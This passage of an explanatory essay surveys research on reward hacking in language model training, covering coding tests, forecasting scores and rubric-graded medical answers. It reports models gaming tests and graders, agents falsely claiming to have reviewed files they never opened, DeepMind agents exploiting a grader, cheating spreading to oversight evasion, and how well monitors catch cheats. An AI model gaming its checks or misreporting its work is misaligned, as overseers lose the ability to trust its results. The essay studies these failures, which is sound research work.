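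The larger version also tested the bell-curve formula from the table of 1,000 replies. With a correlation of about 0.50 between score and true reward, the formula predicts that the scorer will achieve half of what a perfect judge would, but the scorer achieved 0.32. Language models judging real code without running it did better than the formula predicts. One with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 0.74 when choosing among 32 candidates, because it ranked the top candidates well.

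Reddy M and Karmakar then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve short Python problems. They ran the training four times for 400 steps, changing only the reward.

| Source of reward | Final score from that source | Final true reward, from running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Scorer updated with a language model's judgments | 0.530 | 0.288 |
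| Scorer updated by running 10% of the programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running the tests | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Under the scorer that was never updated, true reward peaked at 0.617 and then fell 90% to 0.063, and the model ended up writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long. The run rewarded by the tests themselves also finished well below its peak of 0.687. Reward and true reward are identical in that run, so its decline can't be a Goodhart effect, and unstable training may also explain some of the decline in the other runs. Each figure comes from a single run. Even so, the gap between 0.063 and 0.460 is hard to attribute to unstable training.

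### Whether checkable skills are hacked more

The best-documented reward hacking is in coding, which is a problem for the claim that judgment is more exposed. Researchers have counted thousands of cases of models cheating on tests, some of them blatant. Nobody has a comparable record for career advice. If exposure means how often a model games its reward, verifiable skills look more exposed than judgment.

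There are decent reasons to think this reflects a real difference. A coding agent often works on the same machine as its tests and can sometimes change them, whereas a model giving career advice only sends text and has no such access to its rater. A trick that fools a test suite once will also generally fool it every time, and a reliable trick makes even a checker with few false positives dangerous. Confident prose is a less reliable trick, because it may impress one rater and annoy the next.

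The problem also arises in mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures in 2026. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did, and about a quarter of all 100 agents reported the cheating. The system around a formal proof checker may have many exploitable flaws even when the checker itself has few.

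One reply is that coding gets far more optimization pressure. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers began to see reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. DeepSeek's much shorter training on its preference model also fits this. *ImpossibleBench* includes a small test of pressure within a task, in which models could make several submissions with feedback instead of one. On average across models, this raised legitimate passes on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the versions with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

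A proper test of this reply holds the pressure fixed and changes the proxy, as the four Python runs did. The skill and number of steps stayed the same, and the learned scorer did far worse than the tests. That supports the reply, though the runs used only one small model and one weak scorer. Even if the reply is right, coding may still be the more heavily gamed skill in the models people use, because it gets more pressure.

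Another reply is that coding hacks are easier to find and patch. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although performance on the ordinary tasks also fell. Making the tests read-only preserved performance but stopped only the cheating that involved editing them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a language model so effective at spotting clear cases of gaming that held-out tests added little. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built a system that automatically audits benchmarks for them. It is hard to imagine a similar checklist for flaws in a rater's idea of good advice.

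But detection gets worse as the code gets more complicated. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the self-contained LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Catching a cheat may also not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw a teammate's cheat labeled as rejected, most copied it anyway.

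The reply is strongest where someone can rerun the work, and much of coding isn't like that. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Runs with such false claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. The researchers detected the false claims by comparing each report with a log of the agent's actions, but a user who reads only the report has no failing test to reveal them.

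Cheating on code is also easier to count than bad advice. Zhong and colleagues could count cheats because they knew that every pass was illegitimate. An "impossible" career question is much harder to design, since there is no agreed answer for a test to contradict. Pleasing but bad advice therefore doesn't add to the statistics on cheating, however often a model gives it. Gray Swan measures sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen 17.0% for that and 18.6% for reward hacking. But the two tests use different tasks and definitions, so we can't conclude from the similar figures that the skills are equally exposed.

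The objection defeats the simplest version of the claim, because nobody has shown that models game judgment more often than tests. For agents with access to their own tests, the opposite may well be true. A narrower version still holds. For the same amount of training, a learned scorer can go wrong much further than a test suite, and people have fewer ways to notice.

### How the habit might spread to judgment

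Coding and judgment have separate proxies, but the same model writes code and gives career advice. If training on tests teaches it a general habit of doing whatever scores well, flaws in coding rewards could damage its judgment too.

Evidence is mixed on how far cheating spreads from one task to another. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on minor reward hacks also hacked in other settings, including ones that required serious harm and evading oversight. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an August 2026 Anthropic study which found that models that had learned to cheat in training developed more serious misbehavior. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had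 seen no submissions. That effect came from what the agents had read, not from training.

For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and had more trouble than they expected getting models to learn to hack. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to another, while GPT-OSS models do so much more readily. If some models barely transfer the habit between coding problems, we can't assume that it transfers from coding to career advice.

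Any effect on advice would also depend on what the model had learned from coding. Editing a test file has no counterpart in a conversation about quitting a job, but working out what the grader wants and supplying it does, because a model could learn that raters like to hear that their plan is sound. The model might then encourage the bored employee with four months of savings to quit, partly because it had been rewarded for passing software tests.

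That is speculation, but researchers could test it directly. They could train two copies of a model on the same coding problems, one with tests that are easy to game and one with tests that aren't, then have assessors who had no part in the training compare the copies' career advice. If the first copy gave more flattering and less useful advice, better software tests would be one way to protect a model's judgment.

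## Forecasting, where the truth arrives late

A test suite scores a program within seconds, but nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. On the evening of April 17, a forecaster can't check whether tomorrow's high in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F, but a day later the answer is available. Career advice may suffer from both late feedback and the lack of an agreed right answer. Forecasting has only the first problem, so it helps show how much damage delay does by itself. It also takes judgment, since a forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence with no rule for combining it.

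### A score that rewards honesty

The standard penalty for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. Someone who reports 70% pays 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. Reporting 90% cuts the penalty to 0.01 if the event happens but raises it to 0.81 if it doesn't, and the expected penalty is 0.25. In general, for a true chance q and a report p,

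expected penalty = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Other scores can look just as reasonable without rewarding honest probabilities over exaggerated ones. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would average a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Accuracy counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it gives the same credit for 51% as for 100%.

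If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly says 70% will get a better Brier score on average than one who says 90%. But the one who says 90% will score better whenever the event happens, which is on 70% of questions. The honest forecaster's average lead is only 0.04, and it takes about 84 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

Honest forecasting is also the best strategy only for someone who wants a good average score. Suppose 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 US election, and the odds are even. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes one party will win scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but gives an even chance of beating every honest rival. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*,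 warn that picking the top model on a benchmark can favor such overconfidence.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But it is easy to be well calibrated without distinguishing between questions. If 40% of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Someone who can sort the same questions into a half with a 70% chance and a half with a 10% chance is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.15.

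The less useful of two forecasters can be better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, but the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to about 0.0085.

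A model rewarded only for calibration could therefore learn the base rate and ignore the news. The Brier score prevents this, but its average gives little weight to rare events. If a model always reports 5% for events that happen 5% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.0475, so even perfect foresight can't improve the score by more than that. Modest progress on questions with near-even odds can improve it by twice as much. Favoring those questions may be the wrong priority if the rare events are wars or pandemics.

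### Training on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 yes-or-no questions. 10,000 came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. A language model generated the rest. The model being trained saw news from before a chosen date, reasoned and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions.

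| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the starting model and the market, and a small model overtook a much larger one.

It also had side effects. In a version that used the same formula as DeepSeek, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Dropping the formula's division by the standard deviation reduced this share to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalizing these outputs made them rarer but did not eliminate them.

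The division changes which forecast training favors. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model tries two forecasts, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, 90% scores better by 0.03. If it doesn't, 90% scores worse by 0.17. On average, 90% scores worse by 0.01, as it should. The division makes the two gaps the same size, so 90% now does better on average because the event happens four times out of five. The algorithm therefore no longer optimizes the proper score the developers chose, and training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

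In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for questions with several possible outcomes. In their experiments, the division steadily worsened the probabilities but hardly changed accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues' own system does its own research and returns to each question on several dates before it resolves. Training raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors on every option, so it runs higher than the usual one, and equal odds on every option would score 0.771. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence. Ye and colleagues also tested an earlier training method that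 supplies the evidence in advance. The resulting model made only 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Training the model only to forecast from supplied evidence may have weakened its research, which earned no reward.

That earlier method comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), in which Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions made from news stories. The model had to name an answer, such as Ukraine's next prime minister, and say how likely it was to be right. Under their Brier-style reward, an answer given with zero confidence earns exactly 0, right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, so the model gains almost nothing by trying. It answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Adding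 a bonus for right answers cut this to about 4%. Rewarding right answers alone made the model's confidence so unreliable that always reporting zero would have scored better.

Training a model on different proper scores can lead it to forecast differently, even though the scores agree on the best forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model trained with five such scores as rewards. The Brier score on 965 new questions improved from 0.186 to about 0.165 under the two best rewards, but only to 0.173 under one that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Always reporting the base rate would have scored 0.204. Calibration error ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. The main comparison used one run per reward, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

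The researchers could spot these faults by reading the output or comparing forecasts with outcomes, and they could test each repair on new questions. The faults were unlike the Python model's collapse under a fixed learned scorer. Chandak and colleagues also found that the improvement in calibration carried over to general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Models against expert forecasters

Outcomes can also be used to grade a forecaster who is better than any available rater. This is starting to matter as AI systems catch up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares the two groups. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have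 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall, and one from the company Cassi AI had edged ahead on the platform questions. The institute's earlier trend line had pointed to parity in late 2026.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with new systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has a stake in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

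Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters reliably beat that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Parity on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than it looks. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters on how much they improve on the crowd, so that copying would earn no credit.

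### What delay costs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and a program scored the model's answers at each step almost immediately. The run would take 28 years if each step had to wait a day for its questions to resolve, and 2,600 years if each had to wait three months.

The system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts in the evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening and then updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds. But the system uses only questions that should resolve the next day, and drops any whose outcome it can't find.

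Most researchers instead test models on past questions and hide everything that happened after a chosen date. This method, called backtesting, lets answers leak in several ways. One is that the fact that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues use the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows its forecast will be graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another allowed this deduction.

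Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A model's training data may also include information about events after its stated cutoff date.

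A leak acts like a false positive in a mathematics checker, because the model earns reward for a right answer it reached the wrong way. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions their pipeline selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

Training can also leak answers. A model that learns who won an election has a large hint about who won the primaries. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues went through their questions only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model "learns the future." This limits how much training each question can support. It also mostly teaches short-range forecasting, since the model has always just learned what happened up to the day before. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training,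 which again means waiting for the outcomes.

The need for answers also shapes which questions researchers ask. The five-score comparison used questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and excluded any that couldn't be resolved unambiguously. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of candidate questions, most often because the news story didn't clearly settle the answer. These choices are sensible for getting a clean reward, but they give a model plenty of practice at predicting London's temperature next Sunday and very little at predicting whether a new law will have done any good in ten years.

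So delay doesn't corrupt the Brier score. It makes the score expensive, and most of the trouble comes from attempts to get it sooner.

### Kind and wicked environments

People need good feedback too. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, and Klein the successes of experts such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions and can spot dangerous infections before blood tests detect them. Kahneman and Klein thought the cues for long-term political forecasts were close to worthless, and cited Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no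 better at these forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarizes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment. Hogarth's best-known wicked example is an early 20th-century physician who had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease, which would have earned his predictions an excellent Brier score.

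By these definitions, late feedback can still be kind if it is accurate. But Kahneman and Klein describe how skill at one task creates false confidence at another. A financial analyst may get ample feedback on short-term calls, while feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." A model trained on questions that resolve within a few weeks could be similarly overconfident about the next decade. Chandak and colleagues found that training made their model's long-term forecasts more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

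The human limits may not fully apply to machines. Kahneman and Klein note that simple algorithms often beat people where cues are weak, largely because the algorithms use those cues consistently. A language model can also practice on 100,000 questions, far more than any political analyst will see resolved.

### What the score leaves out

The bored employee with four months of savings might ask how likely layoffs are by June. A model could estimate the chance at 70%, and by July anyone could score that forecast. But the score wouldn't show whether quitting was wise, because that also depends on the savings, the other jobs available and how much the person minds being bored.

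*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates the forecast from the decision in a much simpler setting. The researchers replayed archived bets on Polymarket with the same forecasts and prices, changing only the rule for choosing which bets to make and how much to stake. Any difference in profit therefore comes from the rule, and the forecasts' Brier score doesn't reflect it. Profit is easy to measure, but nobody may ever observe how a piece of career advice turned out.

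Forecasts about the decision itself are also hard to check because they depend on what the person chooses. The question "If you quit now, how likely are you to have a better job within a year?" can be resolved only if the person quits. If a model wrongly puts the chance at 10%, the person may stay because of that estimate, and no outcome will reveal the mistake. Levitt's coin-flip study avoided this by randomly steering some people toward each choice, but few people would accept that for every decision they ask about.

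An outcome score, like a proof checker, evaluates the answer but not the choice of question. Chandak and colleagues point out that the most important events to forecast are often ones nobody thought to ask about. The employee might gain more from asking whether another team has an opening than from a more accurate estimate of the layoffs, but a Brier score gives a model no credit for suggesting that question.

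## Medical and scientific answers graded by rubric

Most medical answers never get an outcome score like the ones used for forecasts. Someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets and reads the reply, but nobody records what happens next. A doctor could still check the facts, so the reply is easier to grade than career advice. But no doctor can read the millions of replies in a training run, so developers have another model grade them.

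### How a learned grader fails under pressure

A common grader is a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its replies get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against each of them. Because they treated the gold score as the true quality of a reply, they could check any reply at any point in the optimization.

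They applied pressure in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the small reward model picks the best of n replies. They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a d of about 2.43. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

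reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, set so that the starting model scores zero. The researchers estimate α and β from the data, separately for each method. Roughly, α is how much quality improves per unit of d early on, and β is how quickly further optimization reduces that gain.

Under best-of-n, quality peaks at distance d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak gain is 1.00, reached by picking from about 147 replies. The gain falls to 0.95 when picking from 1,000 replies and to 0.66 when picking from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

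Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization produces replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. A penalty on KL divergence did no more than stopping training early would. Under some simplifying assumptions, collecting new labels k times during training should add βd log k to the final score, but it wouldn't fix the part of the loss caused by ordinary noise.

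Later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and accounted for how much preference data the small models had. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

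All of these curves measure the gap between one model and another. If the gold model overrates confident prose, its inflated scores are still treated as the truth in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the further gap between raters' labels and what people want. For example, a rater may prefer an answer that only looks right.

### Splitting a grade into criteria

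A rubric replaces the single number with a list of things to check, written for each question. An expert or a language model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. The model in training then writes several answers, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. A program combines the verdicts:

reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

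Here are three possible criteria for the question about ibuprofen, with the judge's verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −2 | No | Yes |

The short answer earns 5 points for the warning and 2 for avoiding the unsafe dose, so its reward is 7/10, or 0.7. The long answer earns 5 + 3, for a reward of 0.8. As with mathematics, training favors the answer with the higher reward, which here is the one with the unsafe dose. Every verdict is correct, so the error comes from the rubric's weights.

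A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. A reward model has both problems too, but they are hard to tell apart because the trainer sees only one number.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They ran the training for each subject once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

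Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just started crediting. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
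| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel would have refused in about 10% of its medical verdicts. By the end, the panel would have refused nearly two-thirds of the judge's new credits. The first figure covers all verdicts and the second only new credits, but the rise during training is what one would expect if the model was learning which mistakes the judge makes. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points under the weak judge, so a more capable model didn't avoid the problem.

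The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge gave full credit for one. With ibuprofen, a judge might give full credit for a warning about blood pressure when the criterion also required the reason. In other cases the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

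Training under the weak judge still improved the model somewhat. The panel's medical score for the model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 at step 450. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293, and then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it rose to 0.319 and barely fell. The weak judge's own score kept climbing almost to the end, so tracking it would not have shown that training had gone on too long.

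### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the answers had become better overall by comparing the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 questions. Graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they graded without it. The same three frontier models graded both times, so a difference in the graders' capability can't explain the reversal.

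The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers classified the criteria and found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of "include" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest improvement, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical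 answer without knowing more medicine.

A rubric from the same collection shows how this can happen. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces 16 criteria for a question about the chance that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2. The rubric gives credit for listing the six faces of the die, using at least four numbered sections with headings, and typesetting the fraction in a particular way. One criterion asks for a concise explanation, but others, such as the one for four sections, favor a longer answer.

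Rubrics come out like this because someone writing one can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading or tedious. Mahmoud and colleagues say the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, because they didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. They found that answers meeting more "include" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't rise, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from the answers making more claims.

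This comparison has no ground truth. The training judges, the panel and the graders without rubrics are all language models, and they may make the same mistakes. When the researchers checked them on a separate set of answers, the panel members and the strong training judge each agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The judge may therefore have been right about some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected.

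The graders without rubrics weren't quite neutral either. They were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it disfavors the kind of answer that training produced, so the 78.4% might have been lower with plainer instructions. A blind comparison by doctors would be better evidence, and checking whether patients made better decisions would be better still.

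### Paying for the part that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the same problem for employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). For example, a worker might be happy to work 10 hours and have two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Because the employer needs both, we can model the value of the work as the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

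On a flat wage, the worker has no reason to favor either task and is willing to split the time evenly, which produces a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker moves all 10 hours to it, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. The employer does better with no bonus, even if the measurement is perfect. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which can draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

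The medical rubrics measure coverage but mostly don't measure accuracy or brevity. A stronger judge measures coverage better, but on this theory that alone won't protect accuracy and brevity. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues broadly agree. Switching to the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but quality still fell in both.

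The comparison isn't exact, because a model doesn't have a fixed number of hours to divide between covering a topic and checking facts. The conflict is in the answer itself, since each additional claim makes it longer and could be wrong. Still, the theory suggests sensible remedies, which are to train less on the rubric, as DeepSeek did with its preference model, or to find a way to measure what the rubric leaves out.

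This helps explain why mathematics with an answer key is less exposed to Goodhart effects. The key measures everything developers want if they want only right answers, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning.

### Judges with flaws added on purpose

In ordinary training it is hard to know which of a judge's flaws the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced known flaws by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing phrase. They could then track the original score and the bonus separately.

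They tried four kinds of bonus on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a bonus and to 44.4 with a bonus for using particular words. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

In the medical runs, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessing phrases at step 68 but the bonus for self-praise only at step 460. Early in training, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers, whereas self-praise was more common in bad ones. Across the six runs, the more strongly a feature correlated with good answers at the start, the sooner the model exploited it. One likely reason is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever features appear in them. If so, ordinary signs of quality that rubrics tend to reward, such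 as thoroughness, may be the easiest to exploit.

The original judge in these experiments was still a language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where explanations can be scored exactly. A model has to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant features of the request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features account for each decision. The researchers could therefore train a small model with a faulty verifier while computing the true quality of every explanation. The model started with a true score of 0.731.

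| Verifier used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.905 and 0.838 (two runs) |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| Exact, but misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to explain the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Exact, but misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |

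Like the medical rubrics, the check for "enough" features rewards an explanation for including the right things but doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite about eight features when three would be enough. In one run, its score from this verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The medical graders complained about the same padding, but here a program confirms that the explanations got worse.

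Random errors did little harm at a rate of 5% but were damaging at higher rates. In the main set of runs, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much harm as those that underrated them, for the same amount of error in ranking. The researchers repeated the "enough features" run ten times with other models and software. The true score was below that of exact training every time, so the direction of the effect looks reliable. Its size doesn't, because the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

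They also found a useful warning sign by testing each verifier before training. They gave it pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The check for "enough" features did so 21% of the time, while the check on the decision alone did no better than chance. Developers could test a medical judge similarly by inserting known errors into good answers, though this would only test for errors they had thought of.

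### How much the remedies help

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, a method called rubric dropout. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary normally gets credit for being "well-organized". Dropout sometimes removes that criterion, so the trick earns credit less reliably. The method adds no work for the judge.

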